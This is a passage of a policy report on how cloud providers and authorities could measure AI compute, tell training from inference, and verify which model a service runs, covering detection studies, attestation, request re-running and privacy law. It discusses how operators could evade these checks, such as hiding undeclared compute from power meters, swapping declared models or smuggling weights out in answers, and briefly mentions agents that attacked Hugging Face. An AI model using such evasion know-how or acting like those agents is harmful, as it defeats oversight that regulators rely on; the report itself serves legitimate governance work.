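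Serving uses only the forward pass. Reading the prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while *TokenScale* (2025) describes writing the answer as much less compute-intensive. The accelerators may sit idle between requests. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), these changes in workload can make power draw swing within a fraction of a second. But servers read prompts and write answers at different times, so their swings don't line up.

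| Measurement | Large training run | Live service | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Thousands of linked chips, rented without a break for weeks | Chips at several sites, in numbers that may follow demand | A developer reserves a whole cluster for serving |
| Chip utilisation | High and steady | Follows users' activity through the day and week | Large batches of documents also keep chips steadily busy |
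| Memory traffic | A memory-heavy moment when the parameters change | Memory-heavy for as long as the model is writing | Some serving chips only read prompts, which is mostly arithmetic |
| Power draw | Thousands of chips rise and fall together | Many small swings that largely cancel out | Some batch jobs also repeat a regular cycle |
| Network traffic | Regular bursts between machines, little contact with the outside | Requests arrive and answers leave all day | Text takes up very little bandwidth |

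The difference between power fluctuations in training and inference grows with scale. The combined power of 100 independent copies of a model serving users fluctuates only about ten times as much as one copy's, because most of the rises and falls cancel out, while a training run on 100 times as many chips has swings 100 times as large. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts an H100's power at about 100 watts when idle and 700 at full load. If 100,000 of them switched between the two in step, the site's demand would swing by about 67 megawatts.

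There is less evidence on network traffic. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) recorded traffic among one server and three other machines training a small image-recognition model, and found a burst during each backward pass and almost no traffic in between. Large runs exchange data for the same reason, but among far more machines. For live services, *FineServe* (2026) found that the busiest 5% of seconds carried nearly 9.5% of an hour's requests, even in the least bursty group of models it examined.

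### How a provider would classify a job

A provider can rule out large training runs by most customers from billing records alone. A customer with 200 H100s would need about 40 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, so the provider knows the customer isn't doing one without having to classify its workload. Heim and colleagues suggest filtering customers by size first, which leaves a small number to examine closely.

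For those customers, Marlstone could follow a proposed process in Rotterdam. It would list the types of cluster it rents out that can train a leading model, then record known training and serving jobs on each type. It would use the recordings to set simple rules or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new recordings into categories. If the classifier disagreed with Pellworth's declaration or had low confidence, Marlstone would ask Pellworth for an explanation.

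In Groningen, where Marlstone has no chip measurements, the only evidence would be the declaration, the bill and the power supplied to the machines.

### Counting operations

The simplest estimate of a customer's compute comes from the bill:

operations = accelerators × rated speed × time × assumed utilisation

A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 10¹⁵ OP/s per chip. The bill would be the same whether the customer used 40%, 25% or 10% of that capacity. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU's training threshold. At 25% it would be 6.5 × 10²⁴ and at 10% it would be 2.6 × 10²⁴, both below the threshold.

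Small choices in these estimates matter even when experts make them. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. At the rated speed used here, the same cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10²⁶.

The second approach replaces the assumed utilisation with a measured one. Accelerators have built-in counters that can record how many instructions they execute, and a provider can also measure how much data moves in and out of their memory. If the counters showed that the 10,000 chips had averaged 22% of their rated speed, the estimate would be 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Heim and colleagues treat even a measured total as an upper bound for any one job, since some of the operations may be unrelated to it.

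Providers have to be careful about what "utilisation" means in their records. Mughees and colleagues say that accelerator utilisation in training often approaches 80%, twice the 40% that Heim and Egan assumed. Both figures could be right, because Nvidia's standard utilisation reading gives the share of time a chip is doing any work, and a chip can work all day at far below its rated speed. A provider that multiplied this reading by the rated speed could report twice as many operations as the customer performed.

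Power readings are a poor substitute for counters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much undeclared computation an operator could add without the total energy looking too high. The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the data and where the chip stores the data, and a meter outside the machine shows none of these. Using measurements on Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, they found that in the worst case the meter could not rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure fell to 0.059 under added restrictions, one of which was that the inspector could re-run the declared work under known conditions. These worst cases assume a dishonest operator, and an ordinary customer's estimate would be closer. They still suggest that an authority shouldn't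 convert electricity readings into operations and treat the result as a measurement.

The earlier estimate of a building's chip count from its energy report needs a similar correction. It assumed that a server with eight H100s draws its rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that the highest average in its training measurements was 7.79 kilowatts. At that level, the 280 gigawatt-hours in the example could run about 33,000 H100s for a year instead of 25,000.

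The provider estimates the volume of inference by multiplying total accelerator-hours by the share of time spent on inference. For Pellworth, a 65% share gives about 34 million accelerator-hours in the quarter. That is 3 × 10²⁵ operations at 25% utilisation, 1.2 × 10²⁵ at 10% and 6 × 10²⁵ at 50%. A five-percentage-point error in the inference share would change the estimate by only about 8%. The uncertainty about utilisation is therefore much larger than any plausible classification error, and a report in accelerator-hours is more dependable than one in operations. A managed model service can avoid most of this uncertainty because it knows the model and counts the tokens.

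### The detection studies

For several years, the usual evidence that classification works was *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), whose best classifiers were right at least 95% of the time. The paper used records of 3,430 hand-labelled deep-learning jobs from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with seven measurements for each chip, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power.

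*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) introduced the task of telling one type of model from another. It describes the labelled data as AI training jobs, so the classifiers were not trained on inference. Heim and colleagues described a result on this task roughly correctly, as accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same result as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, which is a different claim.

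The figure may also overstate how well the classifier performs on the task it was tested on. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings, and Weiss and colleagues divided the recordings, not the jobs, between training and testing. The classifier could therefore have been trained on one chip's recording and tested on another's from the same job. Heim and colleagues added that such studies use more standardised software and fewer kinds of hardware than a commercial cloud.

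Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether readings from chips can distinguish training from other work. They made 1,404 recordings on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's to those in large data centres. The recordings covered training (867), inference (352) and other work (185), such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they took nine readings that Nvidia's standard software provides, including utilisation, memory use, power and temperature. These readings don't slow the customer's work, whereas an alternative based on detailed profiling adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

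Rahman and Tajdari's classifier identified whether a chip was training with 98.2% accuracy, using half a minute of readings. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. They kept each recording entirely in either the training data or the test data, which avoids the weakness in the 2022 study. When they trained the classifier on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4%, though many of the same jobs had probably run on the other eight.

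The study attributes the result to the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it once. This is a reliable physical difference, but a provider can't use it directly without knowing how much text its customer is processing. The provider has to rely on patterns in the readings instead, and those might differ at a larger scale. The largest machines in the study had eight chips, while a leading developer's training run uses tens of thousands.

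The readings must also be genuine. A cloud firm that controls the software beneath its customers' programs can collect them itself. A customer renting a bare machine controls that software instead, and a developer with its own data centre controls both the hardware and the software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores timing and memory measurements for cases where neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted, but it is an early step.

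Someone could instead measure the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the electrical current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 25 kinds of non-AI work and of 17 open-weight models in training and inference. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current during the parameter update, when the chip is mostly moving data in and out of memory.

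Reducing the sampling rate 256-fold hardly affected accuracy, so cheaper equipment might be enough. But the tests used a single chip, and each job ran continuously in a loop. A live service has gaps, bursts and a changing mixture of requests, and nobody knows how well the method works under those conditions. It also requires someone to enter the data centre and attach probes to the servers, which would suit an inspection better than a quarterly report.

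A meter on the building's power supply would be much less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for training's regular pulse in the power draw of a whole facility. The pulse's frequency drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test that expects a fixed frequency fails. The paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. The method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases where the facility was mainly running inference.

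Every power reading in that test came from a simulation. The training model draws on published measurements, but the authors built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real data. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provides public power recordings of real H100s during training, fine-tuning and inference, but it too relies on simulation to scale up from individual servers to a whole building. The method also needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, so hourly readings would not work.

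Deliberate disguise lowers the accuracy of all these methods.

### False alarms

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large workloads that customers have declared as something other than training, and 20 of them are training runs. A test that is right 95% of the time would correctly flag 19 of the 20. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,980, which is 499. Of the 518 flagged workloads, only 19, about one in 27, would be undeclared training.

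The 2026 results improve on this, but not by as much as their accuracy suggests:

| Test | Undeclared runs flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's error rates | 20 | 305 | 6% |
| Kimpson and colleagues' simulated rates | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Same detection rate, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases | 19 | 10 | 66% |

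In Rahman and Tajdari's data, more than 97% of the recordings that the classifier flagged were of training. The share falls to 6% in the table only because training makes up 0.2% of the provider's workloads, whereas it made up most of their recordings. A published accuracy figure is therefore little help in estimating how many accusations would be right without an estimate of how common the offence is.

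Repeated measurement reduces false alarms to some extent. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the evidence from a whole day and had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. This works when the errors are random, but it does not help if a customer's lawful job looks like training all day.

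The size filter is more reliable. If only 500 of the 10,000 workloads are large enough to matter, and they include all 20 undeclared runs, the 95% test would produce 24 false alarms and catch 19 real cases. A provider could ask those 43 customers what they were doing. Without the filter, the test would flag 518 workloads, too many to sensibly report to the government. Heim and colleagues were right to worry that even a 5% error rate could be too high for automatic reports.

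Classification errors matter much less when an authority wants totals. Suppose training accounts for 40% of a provider's accelerator-hours. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the provider would estimate 41.4%, which is accurate enough for mapping national compute use. But if training accounted for only 2%, the estimate would be 5%, more than double the true share. A provider could correct for this if it first measured its classifier's error rates on its own customers.

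### Where training and inference blur

In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating the answers that the model learns from. Generating fifty solutions to a mathematics problem takes the same computation as answering fifty users, so the chips doing it should look much like chips serving users. Developers don't appear to publish how much of their compute they use to generate these answers.

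Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training another model. A developer might run a model for a month to write textbook exercises, then train another model on them six months later. No parameters change during that month, so every measurement would correctly show inference. Whether the month's work also counts as part of training depends on whether the developer trains on the exercises, which would happen after the report is due, or not at all if they turn out to be bad.

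A detector can also misclassify inference as training. Kimpson and colleagues point out that large batches of offline inference, such as testing a model on thousands of questions, can repeat a regular cycle and set off their detector. They note the same risk for groups of chips that only process prompts. Both are lawful and common ways to run a model, so the same customers would probably be flagged repeatedly.

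Many services also adapt models for their customers while serving them. A bank might fine-tune a model on its own documents in one part of a cluster while its staff use an earlier version in another. Fine-tuning is training, but usually on a small scale. Kimpson and colleagues included several small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background of their simulations, amounting to a tenth of the peak power. Their detector was designed to find one dominant run, and they acknowledge that at a site where small jobs are permitted, a building's power readings would not show which job produced a signal or how large that job was.

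Mixed clusters cause a simpler problem. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, serves users on 8,000 of them for twelve hours a day and on 4,000 for the other twelve, and trains on the rest. Serving takes up 144,000 of the 240,000 daily accelerator-hours, or 60%. The contract doesn't show this split, and a meter on the building measures only the total. Better measurement can solve this problem, because a provider with readings from each chip could classify each half-minute as training or inference and add up the hours.

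Measurement can't resolve the first two problems, because they depend on how the outputs are used. The provider can estimate how long the chips spent running a model forward and how long they spent changing its parameters, but only the developer knows whether the outputs went to customers, to staff or into training the next model.

A form that uses "inference" without specifying which of these is meant will produce false discrepancies. Suppose that two thirds of the 30% that Pellworth declared as building and testing consisted of generating answers for reinforcement learning, producing synthetic data and testing finished models. Marlstone's classifier would then classify about 85% of the hours as inference, while Pellworth declared 65%. An official might well suspect Pellworth of hiding something, although both figures would be accurate.

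One more line on the form would solve this. Pellworth would state how much of its building and testing consisted of running models without changing them, in this case 20 percentage points. Marlstone could then compare the sum, 85%, with its measurements. The form should also let providers enter a share that they couldn't classify. Otherwise they would have to assign doubtful hours to one category or the other, and officials would think the figure was more precise than the measurements support.

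Marlstone still couldn't confirm how Pellworth divided the 85% among users, staff and development. It could partly check the share for outside users, because their requests and answers have to cross the data centre's internet connection. At the 0.7 trillion tokens a day estimated earlier, this traffic would be about 3 terabytes a day, which a provider that meters traffic would notice. If almost nothing left the site, the claim that 55% of the hours served outside users would be hard to believe. But a developer that sent synthetic data to another data centre would also produce outgoing traffic, so traffic alone is weak evidence of outside use.

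## Identifying the model being served

Even if Marlstone could measure Pellworth's inference hours exactly, it wouldn't know which model Pellworth was running. The 13,200 accelerators that Pellworth said were serving outside users could have been running Pellworth's own Pell-3, an open-weight model, or a stolen copy of a competitor's model. All three could produce similar bills and power readings. Memory use doesn't help much either, because serving software commonly reserves most of a chip's memory regardless of the model's size.

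It matters which model is being served, because a trillion tokens a day from a leading model without its safeguards would be more worrying than a trillion from a small translation model.

Marlstone only rents out the machines, so it can't identify the model running on them, whereas a managed model service can. Ansari found that the four vendors he examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) all count the tokens each request uses, so they could break their reports down by model.

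A hosted model's label isn't always accurate. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for verifying hosted models, lists ways a service can save money by replacing the advertised model with something else, such as a smaller model, a compressed copy, or a stored answer to a similar question. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original parameters.

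Some mismatches are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes made Claude answer English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters. A managed service would have to check its own systems before vouching for what they ran.

### Declarations and spot checks

The easiest method is to ask the customer. The law could require customers to provide the model's name, its version and a hash of its parameter file. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Calculating the hash for a large model should take well under an hour.

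Anyone can calculate the hash of a published open-weight model, so an official could immediately recognise one from its hash. The developer of a closed model could register its hash with the authority without handing over the parameters. Bruckner notes that services often offer the same parameters under several names, including a "latest" label that moves from one version to the next, so the version should be a dated one.

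The authority would still have to trust the customer, who could submit the hash of one model and run another. But the hash would make a lie easier to prove, because investigators who obtained a copy of the parameters after an incident could compare its hash with the declared one.

Marlstone could make the declaration checkable sooner through a contract requiring Pellworth to keep it current and admit an inspector at short notice. The inspector would choose a server at random, calculate the hash of the parameters it was using, and compare the result with the declaration. The inspector would need to use their own software, because Pellworth could write a program that always displayed the expected hash. This would give an outsider access to a machine that holds Pellworth's most valuable file. An independent inspector would be better than Marlstone's staff if Marlstone also sold AI models.

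Inspections would mainly require staff time, and each would cover only the model being served at that moment. Cloud contracts commonly restrict what customers may do, but providers do not appear to inspect customers' models routinely.

Officials can test a public service remotely. Bruckner's method works because models asked for random answers favour some over others, in patterns that differ by model. When he repeatedly asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. He put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, at a total cost of $34.44. To check a service, he compares its spread of answers with that of a trusted copy of the model it claims to run.

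The test wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. These rates understate the error to expect in practice, because the true claims came from splitting one model's answers into two halves. When the same model was compared at two different companies, 10 of the 34 pairs differed by more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models did. The companies might have compressed or updated the model, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions.

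Officials with a copy of the parameters could use a stricter test, which compares whole answers. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, reports that this test typically caught changes about 77% of the time with ten samples per prompt. Officials without the parameters of a closed model could only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. Neither test works on a model that Pellworth uses only internally, because outsiders can't send it questions.

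### Attestation from protected chips

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory and sign a statement about what they loaded there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100:

1. The customer starts its software in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the cloud firm's software never has.
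2. The processor measures the software at launch and signs the result. The Nvidia chip signs a report of its own.
3. A verifier somewhere else checks that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the measurement matches the expected software.
4. The Nvidia chip releases the keys for the session only after these checks succeed.

The measurement covers the software loaded at launch, but a model's parameters are usually loaded later from a separate file. To identify the model, the measured software would have to hash that file before loading it and add the hash to the signed statement. An official could then look up the hash in a register.

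This method requires trust in the chip makers, but not in the cloud firm or the customer. Somebody also has to review the measured software, because the signature shows only which program ran, and that program could have been written to state a false hash.

Confidential mode seems to slow inference only modestly. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on the H100's generation of chips, inference dominated by arithmetic ran at close to normal speed in confidential mode, while work that moved a lot of data on and off the chip slowed down. Google Cloud already offers confidential machines with H100s, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

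Large services are harder to verify. On the newer Blackwell systems, a customer can use up to eight linked chips as one confidential group. *The Serialized Bridge* found that the customer could not yet verify the software that manages the links between those chips, and it leaves the fast connections between servers to future work. A verifier today therefore could not fully confirm a service that splits one model across several servers. Ansari found that none of his four vendors offered this kind of attestation through its hosted-model service, although Google sells the underlying machines.

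### When encryption hides the model

If Pellworth moved its work in Groningen to confidential machines, Marlstone would still know the account, the number of chips, the hours and the power draw, but it could no longer read the memory, even if a court ordered it to. Customers on ordinary rented machines rely largely on the provider's promise not to look, while confidential hardware prevents the provider from looking. Customers have good reasons to want this, including privacy law, but it would also stop Marlstone from checking Pellworth's declaration.

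The same hardware could supply the missing information. Pellworth's protected software could sign a short statement containing the model's hash, the number of tokens and the dates, and send it to the authority. The authority would learn which model ran and how much, but wouldn't see any prompts, and Marlstone wouldn't need to learn the model's name.

The chips send such a statement only if the customer's software produces it. A law would have to require large customers to provide it, or providers would have to make it a condition of rental. Otherwise, a customer with something to hide could choose a confidential machine and declare whatever it liked.

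Pellworth could also run Pell-3 on the machines that send statements and a different model on the rest. Marlstone's bill would help because the authority could compare the number of machines rented with the number that had sent statements and ask about any difference.

### Re-running a sample of requests

A checker can also rerun a sample of past requests on a trusted copy of the declared model and compare the answers. But the answers can differ even if the provider used the declared model. Chips round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers slightly changes the total, and that order can depend on how many requests the chip is processing together. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, running the same prompt 1,000 times through the same software produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely next token.

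Karvonen and colleagues allow for this variation. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, based on a number called a seed. In their method, the service and the checker use the same seed. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is usually three to five times faster than generating the answer again. For each token, it measures how far the service's choice was from the one its copy would have made.

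When the service ran the declared model, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The method could reliably detect a copy compressed to 4 bits per parameter within 300 tokens of output. If the service also saved small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough. But the tests used models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard version of the method missed some of the smallest changes when the service and the checker used different types of chip.

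Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to remove the variation altogether. He found a checker could reproduce the calculations exactly if the service recorded five things: the type of chip, the exact parameters, how it split the model across chips, the software versions, and how many requests it processed together at each step. An ordinary processor can then imitate the chip's rounding, so the checker doesn't need the same accelerators. His results cover only Nvidia chips, and one of the models he tested gave varying results because of how its developer had compressed it.

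The chance of catching a service that misreports depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the service:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share misreported)^(number of requests checked)

If a service misreports 0.1% of its requests, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one misreported request. For the earlier example service, which processes a trillion tokens a day, re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the day's work. At 25% utilisation, that is under nine accelerator-hours, or less than $50 at the 2023 price used earlier. Imitating the chips on ordinary processors costs more. For a model half the size of the one in the example, Cankaya's estimates imply about 30 server processors running all day.

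Small-scale misreporting would usually go undetected. If the service misreported one request in 100,000, or about 1,700 requests a day, the same sample would have a 3% chance of catching it. The method can therefore detect a company that has replaced its declared model for a noticeable share of its users, but probably not one that uses a different model for a few dangerous tasks.

Access to the necessary data is a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation. The checker needs the model's parameters and a sample of users' prompts, which a provider like Marlstone has promised not to look at. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a separate checking server on isolated hardware to catch thieves who smuggle out a model's parameters inside ordinary answers. A developer could run a similar server on its own site and give the authority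 only the results, as long as an inspector could examine the server.

Re-running also checks only the requests that the company discloses. If Pellworth handed over complete records for Pell-3 and none for a second model, every answer would still match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and a time for all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The company would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. The proposal is a design outline, and it would require equipment on every connection.

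Some of this is already possible for open-weight models. Karvonen and colleagues have published their software, and anyone can set a hosted model to always choose the most likely token and compare its answers with a trusted copy's. For closed models, cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs that could let a company prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model or the prompt. But the best-known system needs 803 seconds to prove one token from a 13-billion-parameter model. A 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

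*FlashProve-Next* aims for proofs that work at the normal speed of a commercial service and that anyone could check on an ordinary computer. Such a proof would show that somebody had carried out the declared computation, but not which chips they used, so an authority would still need the provider's records to find out where the model ran.

### What "in production" means

Ansari finds that fifteen of his twenty mechanisms already rest on technology in production, but the fifteen do not include the methods that could prove which model is running. By "in production", he means that a major vendor already sells or uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it as it stands.

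| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What the vendors offered in May 2026 | Against a state-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts for each request | In production | All four provided them | Inadequate |
| Signed reasoning and tool calls | In production | Anthropic and Google | Partial |
| Reports of capability tests | In production | Unsigned results | Inadequate |
| Attestation of protected machines | Two to three years away | Google, but not for its hosted models | Partial |
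| Signed certificate for each answer | Five to ten years away | None | Inadequate |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Five to ten years away | None | Inadequate |

Vendors have tools that test a model's capabilities and report the result, but a customer could test one model and deploy another, so the report may not describe the model being served.

Ansari rated 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against a state-level deployer and the other three partial. Most of the mechanisms depend on a cooperative platform, and a state could run models on its own machines. He rated attestation adequate against a deployer with fewer resources, assuming that vendors will build it into their services.

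These ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater independently assessed the readiness of seven mechanisms chosen at random, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari warns against drawing strong conclusions from such a small sample. The ratings are a useful guide to what vendors sell, but weaker evidence of how the mechanisms would perform if someone tried to cheat.

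### A fine-tuned copy of an open-weight model

A Dutch insurer downloads an open-weight model, trains it for a few days on old claims, and rents 2,000 accelerators to serve the result to its customers. The insurer could honestly enter either the original model's name or a new one, such as ClaimsHelper 1, as the model it is running on the reporting form.

The checks would also give conflicting results. The fine-tuned file has a different hash from the original. Re-running requests on the original parameters would probably produce a mismatch. Re-running them on the insurer's own file would produce a match, but this would confirm only that the insurer ran what it declared.

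Testing the model's answers from outside wouldn't conclusively identify it either. Bruckner found that Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek model, still answered most like DeepSeek's models. But an Nvidia model derived from Llama 3.3 answered more like Alibaba's Qwen models than like any Llama, presumably because of the heavy training Nvidia added. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was about as close to a Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

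Whether the insurer's copy counts as the same model depends on why an official is asking. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in the original, officials need to find every large service built on it, including the insurer's. If officials want to know whether the model refuses harmful requests, they should treat the copy as a different model, since researchers have shown that fine-tuning can disable a model's safety training.

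The form should ask for the original model and version, the hash of the file now running, and a line on what changed. The line is needed because fine-tuning and compression both change the hash, and the new hash doesn't show which one happened. Most people would call a compressed copy, which stores the same parameters in fewer bits, the same model.

Some services keep one copy of an open-weight model in memory and add a small file of changes for each customer. A service with 3,000 customers might then run 3,000 variants on the same chips. Listing them all would make the useful entries hard to find, so the service could report total tokens for the original model and separately list only the variants that passed their own threshold.

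## Confidentiality, competition and cost

Privacy objections to a reporting duty are much stronger when an authority re-runs users' requests than when it only counts accelerators.

Most of the evidence on objections to a reporting duty comes from comments that companies and campaign groups sent the Commerce Department about its two 2024 proposals. Commerce wasn't asking for inference data, and many of the commenters represented firms that would have had to pay to comply, so their arguments apply here only with some adjustment.

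### Customer records and users' requests

At 6,000 tokens per request, the service that processes a trillion tokens a day would handle roughly 170 million requests a day, or 15 billion a quarter. A log of those requests would contain medical questions, draft contracts and company code. A capacity report would have one entry per large customer, such as Pellworth's rental of 24,000 H100s, and nobody could work out from that entry what a user had asked.

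US law already restricts providers from passing figures on customers' compute use to a government. Egan and Heim argue that overseeing compute use needs no privacy trade-off because providers already know how much each customer uses, but that is true only of collecting the figures.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. They may not give a government agency a customer's records unless the agency has a subpoena, court order or warrant, or an exception applies, such as the customer's consent or an emergency that threatens life. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, note that Commerce's definition of IaaS closely matches the services the Act covers. Salgado was Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt was the top lawyer for the head of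 US intelligence, so neither is an obvious opponent of government access. They argue that a regulation or executive order can't override the Act, and that the emergency-powers law behind Commerce's proposal doesn't either, because it is older and more general.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a civil-liberties group, and the industry group SIIA (2024) reached the same conclusion. No court has ruled on the argument, but it looks strong.

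The Act protects customer records as well as messages, so a routine report that named Pellworth and gave its accelerator-hours would probably need a new exception from Congress, even though it revealed nothing about any user. A firm can still report on its own machines, as the September 2024 proposal would have required, and a customer can report on itself, as the software trade group BSA (2024) recommended. A provider that builds a cluster for one laboratory under a special contract might fall outside the Act, since it doesn't offer that service to the public. Requiring customers to consent in their contracts is more doubtful, because a court might reject consent that the government had made a condition of renting computers.

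Agencies can still get records in individual investigations. CDT notes that a subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address and means of payment, although it thinks records of internet addresses may need a court order. Detailed usage figures may need one too.

EU law more readily permits a reporting duty that the EU itself creates. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people, not companies. Marlstone's report on Pellworth would contain little such information, perhaps only the duty engineer's name and the details of any individual owners. A provider may process personal data when EU or national law requires it, if the requirement is proportionate.

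Prompts often contain personal data, sometimes about health, which the GDPR protects more strictly. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everybody's calls and messages, even though the records did not include their content. A law that made model services log every request so that an authority could use the logs would face a similar challenge.

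European providers would find an American reporting duty harder to comply with, because a US order doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. They would need another legal ground for sending personal data to the United States. When commenters raised the GDPR before the January 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption.

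Another privacy objection concerns identity checks. The January 2024 proposal applied only to foreign customers, but a provider has to check everyone to find out who is foreign. CDT explains that foreign visitors can get a driving licence, so Americans might have to show a passport instead. Providers would probably keep copies to protect themselves in an audit, and hackers would have a reason to steal them. CDT was particularly worried about journalists and dissidents. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* raised similar concerns about civil-society groups, and Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) warned of a threat to free speech.

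These are good arguments against a rule that covers every account. They are much weaker against a duty that starts at 750 H100s, which would cost about $8 million a quarter at the 2023 price. Customers of that size are companies, and if the duty applied to them regardless of nationality, providers would not need to check passports.

The dispute over how long providers should keep records is more balanced. Commerce proposed two years after an account closes, while BSA wanted at most 90 days because stored data attracts thieves. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had used an account that closed on 13 July, a 90-day limit would have let the provider keep its records until 11 October. That would have been long enough, but only because OpenAI came forward within days. A short limit is reasonable if the law also makes providers preserve records after an incident.

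### Trade secrets

Pellworth's sample filing would be valuable to a competitor. It shows 51.8 million accelerator-hours, 55% of them for outside users. At $5 an hour, Pellworth spent about $142 million that quarter serving customers, and a competitor could compare this with Pellworth's published prices to estimate its profit margin. The jump from 15,000 to 24,000 H100s might reveal a coming product, and a chip supplier that knew how badly Pellworth needed more capacity could charge it more.

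Companies already disclose some of this, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, but a quarterly report with figures for each site would reveal more.

US law can keep such reports from the public. In the September 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act. The president can lift that protection if secrecy would harm national defence. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts information that another statute keeps secret and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a company claiming the second exemption no longer has to prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Having kept the information private should be enough, at least where the government promised confidentiality.

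These protections don't stop theft or leaks. In 2020, journalists published stories based on more than 2,000 leaked suspicious activity reports from banks. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the US commerce secretary's email. Under the draft cluster rule published in the Federal Register in 2024, companies would email their notifications to Commerce, although the department also sought advice on how to collect and store the data. A single database of large AI sites and their customers would be a more attractive target than any one provider's records.

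Companies could report ranges instead of exact figures. Pellworth's reported capacity would then change from "10,000 to 20,000" to "20,000 to 40,000", which a thief would find less useful. But officials could no longer match accelerator-hours across two companies' filings, which is one of the main reasons for collecting them. Storing site addresses separately from customers' names would preserve more of the filings' usefulness.

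### Surveillance and its legal limits

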